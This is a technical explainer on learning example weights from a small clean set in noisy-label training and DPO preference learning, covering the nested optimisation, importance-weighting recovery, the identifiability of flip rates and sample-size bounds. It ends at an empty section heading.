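# Generalisation guarantees for learning example weights from a small clean set, in noisy-label training and preference learning

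## How weights are learned from a small clean set

Supervised learning fits a model to labelled examples, and in most large datasets some labels are wrong. Crowd workers misread images, scraping programs copy labels from text beside pictures, and people who compare two chatbot answers sometimes pick the worse one. A large neural network can fit the wrong labels as well as the correct ones, and it then repeats the errors on new examples. Checking every label costs too much, so many projects have two datasets: a large noisy set of n examples, an unknown share of them mislabelled, and a small clean set of m examples whose labels someone has verified. In the early image experiments, n was around 50,000 and m was at most 1,000.

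Example weighting is one way to combine a large noisy set with a small clean one. Training multiplies each noisy example's loss by a non-negative number, its example weight, and a search looks for the weights that make the trained model perform best on the clean set. Ideally, mislabelled examples get weights near zero. The aim is low clean risk, meaning low expected loss on new examples with correct labels. Low loss on the clean set is biased evidence of low clean risk, because the search used that same set to choose the weights.

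### The nested problem

Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on noisy example i, and C(θ) for its average loss over the m clean examples. The inner problem trains the model for a given list of weights w:

θ(w) = the θ that minimises w₁ℓ₁(θ) + w₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ)

The outer problem picks the weights:

minimise C(θ(w)) over all w with every wᵢ ≥ 0

Such a pair is called a bilevel optimisation problem. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) set up the weighting problem in this form in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*. They require non-negative weights because training that tries to increase some losses tends to become unstable. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant does not change the inner solution, so most methods also fix the total. Jenni and Favaro (2018) make this point in a parallel derivation in *Deep Bilevel Learning*. Bao, Wu and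 colleagues (2021) treat example weights as one kind of hyperparameter among several in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*. The whole approach depends on their assumption that the clean set, though not necessarily the noisy set, comes from the same distribution as the examples the model will later be used on.

To improve the weights by gradient descent one needs the derivative of C(θ(w)) with respect to each wᵢ. If the inner problem has a single, well-curved minimum, calculus supplies it exactly:

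∂C/∂wᵢ = −∇C(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ), taken at θ = θ(w)

Here ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. This is the weighting case of a general formula used in *QNBO* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The formula is used there under the assumption that the inner loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Neural networks do not satisfy this assumption, and for a model with a billion parameters H would have 10¹⁸ entries. A large network also usually has many parameter settings that minimise the training loss equally well, so θ(w) has no definite value until some rule selects one of them. *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) starts from this problem.

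### One update, step by step

Ren and colleagues adjust the example weights during ordinary training, one batch at a time, looking only a single training step ahead instead of solving the full inner problem.

1. Take a batch of noisy examples and give each a provisional weight εᵢ. Make a tentative model step with step size α: θ′ = θ − α(ε₁∇ℓ₁(θ) + ε₂∇ℓ₂(θ) + …).
2. Compute how the clean-set loss of the tentative model changes with each provisional weight. By the chain rule the derivative is −α∇C(θ′)ᵀ∇ℓᵢ(θ). Ren and colleagues evaluate it at ε = 0, where the tentative model is still the current one.
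3. Move each weight from zero against its derivative, replace negative results with zero, and divide by the sum so that the batch's weights add up to one. If every result is zero, all the weights stay at zero.
4. Throw the tentative model away, go back to θ, and make the real step with the new weights.

The derivative in the second step is the exact formula with the matrix H⁻¹ replaced by the number α, which leaves an inner product of two gradients, one of the loss on example i and one of the loss on the clean set. If the inner product is positive, a small step that lowers the loss on example i also lowers the clean-set loss, so the example gains weight. If it is negative, that step raises the clean-set loss, and clipping sets the example's weight to zero.

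A small case shows the arithmetic. Take a classifier that scores an input x by θ·x, with two parameters that both start at zero, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y θ·x)), labels y of +1 or −1, and α = 1. At θ = 0 each example's gradient is −yx/2. The clean set holds one example, x = (0.8, 0.6) with label +1, so its gradient is (−0.4, −0.3). The batch holds two noisy examples:

- Example A has x = (1, 0) and the correct label +1. Its gradient is (−0.5, 0), and the inner product with the clean gradient is 0.20.
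- Example B has x = (0.6, 0.8) and should carry +1, but someone recorded −1. Its gradient is (0.3, 0.4), and the inner product is −0.24.

Clipping turns these into 0.20 and 0, and normalising gives weights of 1 and 0. The real step moves the model to (0.5, 0), and the clean loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513. An unweighted step, with ½ on each example, would have moved it to (0.1, −0.2) and raised the clean loss to 0.713. If B had carried its correct label, its inner product would have been +0.24, the weights 0.45 and 0.55, and the clean loss after the step 0.496, which is lower than the 0.513 reached without B.

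If we replace B with a third example, x = (0.6, −0.8) with the correct label +1, its gradient is (−0.3, 0.4) and the inner product is exactly zero. It gets no weight, even though its label is correct, because the clean set contains nothing like it. The update measures agreement with the clean set, which is a good proxy for correctness only to the extent that the clean set covers the kinds of example that matter. Jenni and Favaro found that when training and validation batches contained different categories, the inner products were too small to be useful, so they made sure that the labels overlapped. Normalising within a batch also means that the weights only rank examples against the others in that batch. Example A would have received weight 1 even if its inner product had been 0.002.

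Other versions also base the weights on the inner product of gradients, but differ in detail. Jenni and Favaro weight whole batches and divide the inner product by a term that grows with the squared length of the training gradient, so that a batch does not gain weight merely by having a large gradient. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version that keeps one weight per example throughout training, adjusts it slightly at each step and clips it to between 0 and 1.

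### Free weights and weighting functions

The method of Ren and colleagues gives each training example its own weight, chosen to improve performance on the clean set. It roughly triples training time. With 1,000 clean images, it raised test accuracy from 68.0 to 86.9 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 40 percent of labels flipped at random. A network trained only on those 1,000 images reached 46.6 percent.

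Those numbers are weaker evidence for learned weights than they look, because weights drawn at random for every batch, with no clean set, reached 86.1 percent. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weighting acts as a strong regulariser, and this seems to explain most of the benefit when the noise is evenly spread. The clean set helps more when labels are flipped towards a particular class. When all the flips went into a single background class, learned weights reached 86.7 percent with ten clean images per class, while random weights reached only 69.5 percent.

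A year later, *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaced the free weights with a weighting function, a small network that takes an example's current loss and returns a weight between 0 and 1. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units, so it learns about 300 parameters instead of tens of thousands of separate weights. The update is the one above, with one more application of the chain rule to reach the function's parameters. Each example pushes those parameters to raise or lower the weight at its loss, in proportion to its gradient agreement with the clean set. On noisy labels, the learned weight fell as the loss rose, which is desirable because mislabelled examples tend to have high loss. On imbalanced classes, the weight rose with the loss. On a million clothing photographs from shopping sites, with labels taken from sellers' text, it rose at first and then fell, which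 suggests that moderately hard examples were useful and very hard ones were mostly mislabelled.

On CIFAR-100 with 60 percent uniform noise, Shu and colleagues report 58.8 percent accuracy with the weighting function and 48.2 percent with free weights. They attribute the gain to stability, as the free weights fluctuated from one epoch to the next. However, when 40 percent of labels were flipped to similar classes, a method that corrects the loss instead of weighting examples did better than the weighting function on both datasets.

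A weighting function with 300 parameters has far less room than 50,000 free weights to fit the peculiarities of a small clean set, which helps with a generalisation guarantee. But if the function depends only on the loss, it must give the same weight to a mislabelled example and a difficult, correctly labelled one whenever their losses are equal, so it may be unable to produce the best weights. *CMW-Net* (2022) makes the weighting function depend on the class as well.

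Both methods are old, but researchers now use the same nested problem to weight training data for language models, at different levels of detail. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) learns one weight per group of training data for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) assigns one per question. In *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a small network gives each synthetic conversation its own weight, which did better than weighting whole sources against the same validation data. The outer problem selects weights for low loss, so the best-performing weights may not match the mix of sources in the validation data. In a test in *Select-then-differentiate*, GPT-2 was trained on a Chinese and an English source, with validation data mixed 60 to 40. The method with the lowest validation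 and test loss was not the one whose weights came closest to 60 and 40.

### Preference pairs and the policy

Much of the interest in noisy labels now concerns preference learning, in which the data are comparisons. A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label recording which response a person preferred. The usual statistical model for such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that

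P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. Only differences matter.

The language model being trained is called a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. It defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. Training starts from a reference model π₀ and usually aims for a policy that earns high reward while staying close to π₀. A coefficient β controls how strongly training penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The older method fits a reward model to the comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy against that reward model.

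Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The best policy for a given reward has a known form: π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What is left is the implicit reward difference:

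u = β log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))

The DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(u) if the label favours y₁ and −log σ(−u) if it favours y₂. This is the logistic regression loss with u as the score, the same loss as in the two-example calculation above. For example, if β = 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of y₁ and halved that of y₂, then u is 0.14 and the implied preference for y₁ is only 53 percent. For an implied preference of 88 percent, the ratio between the two responses' probabilities must grow by a factor of e²⁰, or about half a billion. Such a large change is less implausible when the responses are hundreds of words long.

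DPO already weights pairs implicitly, because each pair's gradient includes a factor that grows as the model ranks the pair more strongly against its label. This factor emphasises the model's mistakes when labels are correct, but among pairs with flipped labels it is largest for those the model ranks correctly. Suppose the model has learned that y₁ is better, with u = 2. The pair gets a factor of 0.12 if its label is correct and 0.88, more than seven times as much, if its label is flipped. An example weight has to counteract this extra emphasis on flipped pairs.

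The nested problem keeps the same form, with DPO losses on noisy pairs as the inner losses ℓᵢ and the average DPO loss on clean pairs as C. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) write out this problem in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, although their main method replaces the clean labels with a consistency test on translated prompts. They also show how to approximate the inner products with little compute and no second derivatives. They compute the outer gradient d once, shift the parameters slightly forwards and backwards along d, and record how each pair's loss changes between the two positions. Dividing that change by the distance between the positions approximates the inner product of d with the pair's gradient.

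### Three claims that go by the name of guarantee

The most common theorems about these methods concern the optimiser. Ren and colleagues prove that, if the steps are small enough and each one uses the whole clean set, the clean-set loss never rises, and the smallest expected squared gradient of that loss over T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Shu and colleagues prove a similar rate for their weighting function. Fang and colleagues prove a faster rate for the full nested problem when the inner loss is strongly convex. All three results concern reaching a point where the loss on the m examples in the clean set stops improving.

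Convergence guarantees cannot explain why weighted training did better than training on the clean set alone in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Plain gradient descent on the clean set has the same kind of guarantee, at the same rate, but it reached only 46.6 percent accuracy, compared with 86.9 percent for weighted training. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that convergence results of this type do not rule out overfitting to the noisy labels.

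Recovery is the claim that some choice of weights makes the optimum on the noisy data equal to the optimum on clean data. Qu and colleagues prove this for DPO, assuming unlimited data and unrestricted weights, and call the result idealised. The result does not involve m or any algorithm.

Only a bound on clean risk counts as a generalisation guarantee, and it must hold for the model that training actually returns, using finite sets and after the clean set has been used to choose the weights. Bao and colleagues observed in 2021 that theory had concentrated on optimisation and left generalisation largely open. Their own stability bound covers one part of the problem, the difference between clean risk and clean-set loss.

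### Four parts of the excess clean risk

Let R(θ) be the clean risk and R* the lowest clean risk a model of the same kind can reach. R* is rarely zero. For example, if people prefer y₁ to y₂ 80 percent of the time, even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.50 on that pair. The quantity to bound is therefore the excess risk, R(θ) − R*.

Let θ(w) now be the model that the training procedure returns with weights w, even if it doesn't fully solve the inner problem. For methods that change the weights during training, w means the whole schedule. Let ŵ be the learned weights, and let w° be the best weights available to the method, chosen without looking at the clean set. w° is a fixed point of comparison, and nobody needs to know its value. By adding and subtracting the same quantities, we can split the excess clean risk of the learned model, R(θ(ŵ)) − R*, into four parts. The last column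 gives an invented example.

| Part | Expression | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Validation gap | R(θ(ŵ)) − C(θ(ŵ)) | 0.12 |
| 2. Outer optimisation error | C(θ(ŵ)) − C(θ(w°)) | −0.08 |
| 3. Sampling error at w° | C(θ(w°)) − R(θ(w°)) | −0.01 |
| 4. Excess clean risk at w° | R(θ(w°)) − R* | 0.04 |
| Total | R(θ(ŵ)) − R* | 0.07 |

In the example, the learned model has a clean risk 0.03 higher than w° would have given, even though the learned weights beat w° by 0.08 on the clean set, because the validation gap outweighs that gain. A convergence theorem applies only to part 2, and only loosely, since a point where the gradient vanishes need not be a minimum. Optimising harder makes part 2 smaller but may make part 1 larger.

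Part 3 is the harmless one. Because w° does not depend on the clean set, C(θ(w°)) is an ordinary average over m fresh examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, for losses between 0 and 1, this average exceeds the true value by at most 0.039 with 95 percent probability when m is 1,000, and by at most 0.12 when m is 100. The examples are no longer fresh if the training set contains the clean set, as Ren and colleagues assume, because the inner problem then trains on the examples that make up C. This is true even if w° is fixed in advance.

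Recovery belongs to part 4, where it shows that good weights exist when data are unlimited. Other obstacles remain. A finite noisy set adds estimation error, which uneven weights make worse, and gradient training may not respond to the weights as the inner problem assumes. The table also leaves out two conditions. First, the clean set must come from the distribution over which R is averaged. Otherwise, part 1 includes a difference between distributions that more clean data of the same kind will not remove. Second, in preference learning R is a loss on collected pairs, but a policy writes its own responses, so a further argument is needed to get from a small total to a claim about what the policy produces.

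## Which weights would undo the noise

The learned model can reach low clean risk only if some choice of weights leads to a good model. With unlimited data such weights exist, and a short calculation gives them. Suppose that the noisy set has the same mix of inputs as the clean distribution and differs only in its labels, which are + or −. For a given input, let the clean posterior η be the probability that a trusted labeller would choose +, and let the noisy posterior q be the probability that the noisy set records +. A model's expected loss on that input is then:

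clean: η · (loss if +) + (1 − η) · (loss if −)

noisy: q · (loss if +) + (1 − q) · (loss if −)

Multiplying the loss by η/q when the recorded label is +, and by (1 − η)/(1 − q) when it is −, turns the noisy expression into the clean one. An example's ideal weight is therefore the clean probability of its recorded label divided by the noisy probability of that label.

Statisticians call this importance weighting, and they often use it when training and test data come from different distributions. Liu and Tao (2014) applied it to label noise in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*. Their result holds for any loss function. Because the weights are never negative, a convex training problem stays convex, which an earlier correction by Natarajan and colleagues could not guarantee. The equality also holds for every model, not only the best one, so it does not depend on how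 flexible the model is.

As an example, take two chatbot answers, y₁ and y₂, where + means that y₁ is better. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer y₁, and a careless process flips each judgement with probability 0.3. Then q = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and a hundred judgements divide like this:

| Recorded label | From people who prefer y₁ | From people who prefer y₂ | Total | Ideal weight | Weighted total |
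|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ better | 56 | 6 | 62 | 1.29 | 80 |
| y₂ better | 24 | 14 | 38 | 0.53 | 20 |

The ideal weights restore the proportion of 80 to 20 without singling out the mislabelled examples. All 62 judgements in the top row get the same weight, although six of them are wrong, and the 14 correct judgements for y₂ get the same low weight as the 24 flipped labels beside them.

Deleting all 30 flipped labels would also leave the right proportion here, 56 to 14, but only because both labels flip at the same rate. If judgements for y₁ flip 30 percent of the time and judgements for y₂ flip 10 percent of the time, deleting the flipped labels leaves 56 and 18, and the apparent preference for y₁ drops from 80 to 76 percent. So giving every wrong label zero weight is not always enough to recover the clean optimum.

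### The same correction in DPO

In DPO, label noise shifts the implicit reward difference u that training aims for. Qu and colleagues work out the shift one pair at a time. With clean labels the expected loss on a pair is −η log σ(u) − (1 − η) log σ(−u). Its derivative with respect to u is σ(u) − η and its second derivative is always positive, so there is a single minimum, where σ(u) = η. Solving for u gives the logit of η:

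u = logit η = log(η/(1 − η))

With noisy labels, the minimum is at logit q instead. For the pair in the table, it moves from 1.39 to 0.49. The model still ranks y₁ first, but by too small a margin. With β = 0.1, the policy's probability ratio of y₁ to y₂, relative to the reference model's, is too small by a factor of nearly 8,000.

Now give the loss a weight w₊ when the recorded label favours y₁ and w₋ when it favours y₂. Setting the derivative of the weighted loss to zero gives e^u = q·w₊/((1 − q)·w₋), or

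u = logit q + log(w₊/w₋)

This is the solution of the inner problem. The outer problem evaluates it on clean labels, for which the best value is logit η. As the ratio w₊/w₋ runs through all positive numbers, u runs through all real numbers, so the outer problem can reach the best value at every pair. It does so exactly when

log(w₊/w₋) = logit η − logit q

This is the recovery theorem of Qu and colleagues. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.90, so a label for y₁ must weigh about 2.45 times as much as a label for y₂. The importance weights in the table have the same ratio. For two flip rates, Qu and colleagues also construct specific weights between 0 and 1, which simplify to Liu and Tao's weights multiplied by a constant.

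The proof needs several premises:

- Selection into either dataset may depend on the prompt and the responses but not on the clean label, and every pair must have some chance of entering both sets. The clean set can then have a different mix of prompts, because η for any given pair stays the same. Keeping only pairs on which two checkers agreed would break this premise.
- Both problems minimise expected loss over a whole population, so n and m are in effect infinite, and training solves the inner problem exactly.
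- The weights and the implicit reward difference can be any functions of the pair, so the best value at one pair never interferes with another. A real language model uses the same parameters for all pairs.
- Both labels are possible at every pair, which means that η and q lie strictly between 0 and 1. If q is 0, the noisy set contains no label in favour of y₁, and there is nothing to weight up.

### How little recovery asks of the noisy labels

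The theorem still holds at a flip rate of 0.5, where q is 0.5 for every pair and the recorded labels are coin tosses. Logit q is then zero, so the weights need a log-ratio of logit η, which means a ratio of 4 for the example pair. If someone had systematically reversed the labels so that q was 0.2, a ratio of 16 would also correct this.

In the coin-toss case, all the information about η comes from the outer problem, which by assumption has unlimited clean labels at every pair. Ordinary DPO on that much clean data would reach the same optimum without the noisy set. The theorem therefore shows that weights can express the right correction, but it gives no reason to think that noisy data improve on clean data alone. A case for using the noisy set has to rest on finite samples, where n is much larger than m, q carries information about η, and the clean set only has to supply what is missing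 to get from q to η.

The ideal weight is also circular, because it depends on η, which training is supposed to find. Qu and colleagues therefore substitute the current model's u for logit η and recalibrate it with learned coefficients. This is reasonable near the clean optimum, but at the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so u is zero for every pair. Later, if the model wrongly prefers y₂, the substitution makes correct labels for y₁ look unreliable, which can preserve the mistake unless the outer objective corrects it.

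Another difficulty is that preference datasets often have just one label per pair. If that label favours y₁, the weighted loss is −w log σ(u), which keeps falling as u grows, so an unrestricted model sends u to infinity whether w is 2.45 or 0.01. Only a weight of zero changes this, by removing the pair's influence on u. The finite optimum in the theorem appears only if the same pair has several labels, or if the model has to treat similar pairs alike, so that their labels average out. In practice, then, weights work through the parameters that pairs share and through limits on training such as early stopping, neither of which the theorem covers.

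The theorem also fixes only the ratio of the two weights at each pair. Multiplying both by the same number leaves the optimum for that pair unchanged, which is harmless if the model is unrestricted. The scale matters for a restricted model, which has to compromise between pairs. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two equally common prompts, with clean posteriors of 0.8 and 0.4. The best shared prediction is 0.6, and Liu and Tao's weights lead to it because the average weight at each pair is 1. Tripling both weights on the prompt with η = 0.8 keeps every ratio correct, and so still satisfies the recovery condition, but it moves the shared prediction to 0.7 and raises the average clean loss from 0.673 to 0.696. Only the weights η/q and (1 − η)/(1 − q), up to a single overall constant, reproduce the clean risk for every model.

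### Constant and label-dependent flips

Whether anyone can find the ideal weights depends on how η and q are related, and that depends on the kind of noise. Let ρ₊ be the probability that the process records a clean + as −, and ρ₋ the probability that it records a clean − as +. Then

q = (1 − ρ₊)η + ρ₋(1 − η) = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η

If ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the same for all examples, one can solve this equation for η and substitute the result into the ideal weights. That gives Liu and Tao's formula:

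w₊ = (q − ρ₋)/((1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)q)

w₋ = (1 − q − ρ₊)/((1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)(1 − q))

The clean posterior has dropped out, and with it the circularity. A large noisy set supplies q, and two more numbers complete the weights.

With constant noise, ρ₊ and ρ₋ both equal a single rate ε. If ε is below one half, the noise pulls every preference towards 50 percent but never reverses it. If p is the clean probability of the recorded label, the ideal weight is p/(ε + (1 − 2ε)p). At a flip rate of 0.3, the weight is 1.36 for p = 0.9, 1 for p = 0.5 and 0.16 for p = 0.05. A model at the clean optimum has a loss of −log p on the example, so the ideal weight depends only on the loss and decreases as the loss grows, which is the shape Meta-Weight-Net learned on noisy labels. A weighting function whose only input is the loss can therefore in principle express the ideal weights for constant noise. If ρ₊ and ρ₋ differ,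 the function also needs the label as input.

In preference data, annotators who tend to pick whichever answer comes first produce label-dependent noise, which can reverse rankings. With ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, a pair with η = 0.6 has q = 0.46, so unweighted training ranks the wrong answer higher. If only the ranking mattered, two constant weights, one for each label, would be enough. In this example, multiplying the loss on every label for y₁ by 1.5 makes the ranking switch at η = 0.5 again for all pairs. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) proves a general version of this for classifiers, building on Natarajan and colleagues. A DPO policy also depends on the strength of each preference, so it needs the full formula.

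All of this requires ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1. The quantity 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ is the slope of q as a function of η. When the rates sum to one, q is the same for every example, so the noisy labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero. When they sum to more than one, the recorded label is evidence for the opposite class. One could then reverse the labels, but one can't tell from the noisy data which case applies. A clean posterior of 0.8 with both flip rates at 0.3 gives q = 0.62, and so does a clean posterior of 0.2 with both at 0.7. As Blanchard and colleagues point out, exchanging the two classes in any solution produces another solution, and the condition rules out one of the two. It allows one rate to exceed one half, provided the other is small enough.

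The most direct way to estimate the two rates is to use clean examples that also have an ordinary recorded label. If the clean set contains 500 verified + examples and the noisy process mislabelled 150 of them, then ρ₊ is 0.30, give or take about 0.04. Estimating two rates requires far fewer clean examples than choosing thousands of separate weights.

Liu and Tao estimate the rates without any clean labels. The equation for q implies that q is never below ρ₋ and equals ρ₋ wherever η is 0. So if some example is certainly negative, the lowest value of q is ρ₋. Likewise, if some example is certainly positive, the lowest value of 1 − q is ρ₊. Such examples are called anchor points, and Liu and Tao argue that most classification problems have them, far from the boundary between the classes. Their method still needs a good estimate of q. Logistic regression did not give one in their tests, so they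 estimate ratios of densities instead. The guaranteed error may then shrink only as the inverse fourth root of the number of examples with the rarer label, in which case halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Taking a minimum also makes the method sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities, since it tends to select the example whose estimate is furthest below the truth.

Anchor points are sufficient but not necessary. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a weaker assumption, mutual irreducibility, is enough when the noise rates satisfy the condition on their total. Mutual irreducibility requires that neither class's distribution of inputs contains the other's as a component. Two bell curves with equal spread and different centres satisfy it, although every input is possible under both. Blanchard and colleagues also show that without this assumption, many combinations of noise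 rates and clean distributions fit the same noisy data, and that the mutually irreducible combination has the most noise.

That choice can be wrong for preferences, because people really disagree. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) uses "noise" only for the uncertainty that labelling adds to a clean distribution, in which labels may already be uncertain. A method that assumes anchor points cannot separate this noise from real disagreement if no pair is unanimous. Suppose the true flip rate is 0.25 and even the most lopsided pairs split people 90 to 10. Then q runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and the minimum rule estimates a flip rate of 0.3. For a pair with a true η of 0.8, q is 0.65, the inferred η is 0.875, and the target for u becomes 1.95 instead of 1.39. The weights would overcorrect and make the policy more confident than people are. A few obviously bad responses,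 which everybody rejects, would supply the missing anchor points, as long as annotators make mistakes as often on obvious pairs as on hard ones.

Newer work on estimating flip rates mostly makes the same assumptions. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) handles any number of classes but assumes that flips depend only on the true label. It also assumes that each label is more likely to be recorded for examples of its own class than for examples of any other. With two classes, this is again the condition ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1.

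### Flips that depend on the example

Annotators make more mistakes on long answers, technical subjects and close calls, so a realistic flip rate varies with the example, which makes the problem much harder. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) notes that, with K classes, label-dependent noise requires K² constants, while example-dependent noise requires K² functions of the input. For two classes, the noisy data give one number, q, at each example, but η, ρ₊ and ρ₋ are all unknown.

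*Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives two cases that no amount of ordinary noisy data can tell apart. In the first, the correct label is certainly + and both flip rates are 0.3. In the second, η is 0.7, ρ₊ is 0.1 and ρ₋ is 0.233. Both give q = 0.7, but their ideal weights differ. In the first case, examples recorded as − should get zero weight. In the second, the errors cancel, so η equals q and every example should keep a weight of 1.

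Liu and colleagues prove that three independent noisy labels for each example are, in general, both necessary and sufficient to identify η and the flip rates. With two classes, there are three unknowns. The number of + labels out of three can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and since the four probabilities sum to one, they supply three independent numbers, enough for the three unknowns. Two labels supply only two. In the example, all three labels are + with probability 0.34 if + is certain and 0.51 if η is 0.7, so three labels distinguish the two cases. Even then, the labels identify the unknowns only up to swapping the classes, so some form of the condition on the flip rates is still necessary.

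This result assumes that each example has one clean label and that the three recorded labels have independent errors. Annotators who share a misconception violate the independence assumption. In preference learning, differences in taste can also violate the assumption of one clean label. If three people each report their own preference accurately, and 70 percent of people favour y₁, the model with η = 1 and a flip rate of 0.3 fits their answers perfectly but treats every minority preference as an error, although the data contain none. Collecting more opinions per pair therefore improves the estimate of q but does not by itself separate disagreement from noise.

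Other approaches replace repeated labels with further assumptions or information:

- Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, assume that similar examples have similar flip rates, which lets nearby examples share evidence.
- *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* uses a score for how much confidence each recorded label deserves.
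- *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) splits the input into a part that determines the clean label and a part that contributes to the errors. The flip rates become identifiable if one can recover the part behind the errors.

None of these assumptions is easy to check from noisy labels alone. One is that similar examples have similar flip rates. This is plausible for blurry photographs but less so for written answers, because two answers can be almost identical in wording while one contains a subtle mistake that most annotators miss.

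A clean set can supply the missing information because it gives direct evidence about η. If flip rates vary freely, however, that evidence is needed at every example, which requires the unlimited clean data of the recovery theorem. With only m clean examples, a method must assume that the noise varies in a simple way. A weighting function builds in that assumption through its choice of inputs. If it takes only the loss and the label, for example, it cannot represent two kinds of prompt with different flip rates.

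### Labels chosen by an adversary

An adversary can choose q separately for every pair, so learning about the noise on one pair reveals nothing about the noise on another. Ideal weights still exist wherever q lies strictly between 0 and 1, but finding them requires knowing η. If people disagree on a pair and the adversary always records the same label for it, whatever the annotators chose, then no ideal weights exist for that pair, because the other label never occurs. The best non-negative weight is then zero, which deletes the pair.

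Liu and Tao recount a result by Kearns and Li for adversaries who can replace a fraction of the training set, at random positions, with examples of their own. For any non-trivial learning problem, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of 5 percent once the adversary controls about 5 percent of the examples. That limit applies to learning from the corrupted sample alone. A learner with a trusted clean set can ignore the noisy data and do at least as well as the clean set allows, so the weights are useful only if they improve on that.

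## What weighting costs in sample size

With unlimited data, the ideal weights make the weighted loss on noisy examples equal the expected loss on clean ones. But training has only n noisy examples, and a weighted average of their losses usually varies more from sample to sample than an unweighted one. This extra variation is easiest to see when the weights are fixed without using the noisy set, so that each example's weight depends only on its own input and label.

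### A bound for weights fixed in advance

*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) analyses training on examples drawn independently from a distribution Q when the model will be used on a different distribution P. It assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the weight w = P/Q is known. In the paper's setting, P and Q share a labelling rule and differ only in how the inputs are distributed. The argument also covers label noise if P and Q are joint distributions over inputs and labels, in which case P/Q is the ideal weight.

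These weights average 1 over the noisy distribution, so their second moment, E[w²], is 1 plus their variance. Write R for the clean risk of one fixed model, R̂ for its average weighted loss on the n examples, and M for the largest possible weight. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + 2M log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2E[w²] log(1/δ)/n)

The proof applies Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the error of an average using the variance of its terms. Since the loss is at most 1, the variance of a weighted loss is at most E[w²]. The largest weight, M, appears only in the term that shrinks as 1/n, which helps when large weights are rare. Suppose 1 percent of examples have weight 50 and the rest about 0.5, so that E[w²] is about 25. With 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the error bound is 0.13. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only M, gives 0.68.

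Training picks a model after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for every candidate at once. For a finite set of candidates, this adds the logarithm of their number to log(1/δ). For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, that logarithm is about 11 billion, which makes the bound useless for any realistic noisy set. Comparing the bound across weightings is more informative than its absolute value. E[w²] multiplies the main term, so weights with a second moment of 2 loosen this bound about as much as throwing away half the examples.

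If weights have no upper limit, M is infinite and the bound fails, even when the two distributions are nearly identical. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, gives the example of two bell curves with variance 1 and means 0 and 0.05. Their ratio grows without limit in the tail, yet E[w²] is only 1.0025, because the huge weights fall where there are almost no data. Cortes and colleagues prove a second bound that needs only a finite second moment:

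R ≤ R̂ + 2^(5/4) √E[w²] · [(p log(2en/p) + log(4/δ))/n]^(3/8)

Here p is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of models is. The exponent falls from 1/2 to 3/8, so halving the error takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of 4 times, ignoring logarithms. An infinite second moment hinders learning in practice. In a two-dimensional test by Cortes and colleagues, learning succeeded when the training data had 0.75 times the spread of the test data. At 0.3 times the spread, where E[w²] is infinite, the error was still close to 50 percent after 5,000 examples.

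Label noise alone limits how large the ideal weights can be. The noisy posterior q is at least (1 − ρ₊)η, the probability that a label was + and stayed +, so the ideal weight η/q is at most 1/(1 − ρ₊). The same bound holds for − labels, with ρ₋ in place of ρ₊. At a flip rate of 0.3, no ideal weight exceeds 1.43, and since the weights average 1, E[w²] cannot exceed 1.43 either. Ideal weights can be very large only if a flip rate is close to 1 or the clean distribution has a different mix of inputs from the noisy data.

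### Effective sample size

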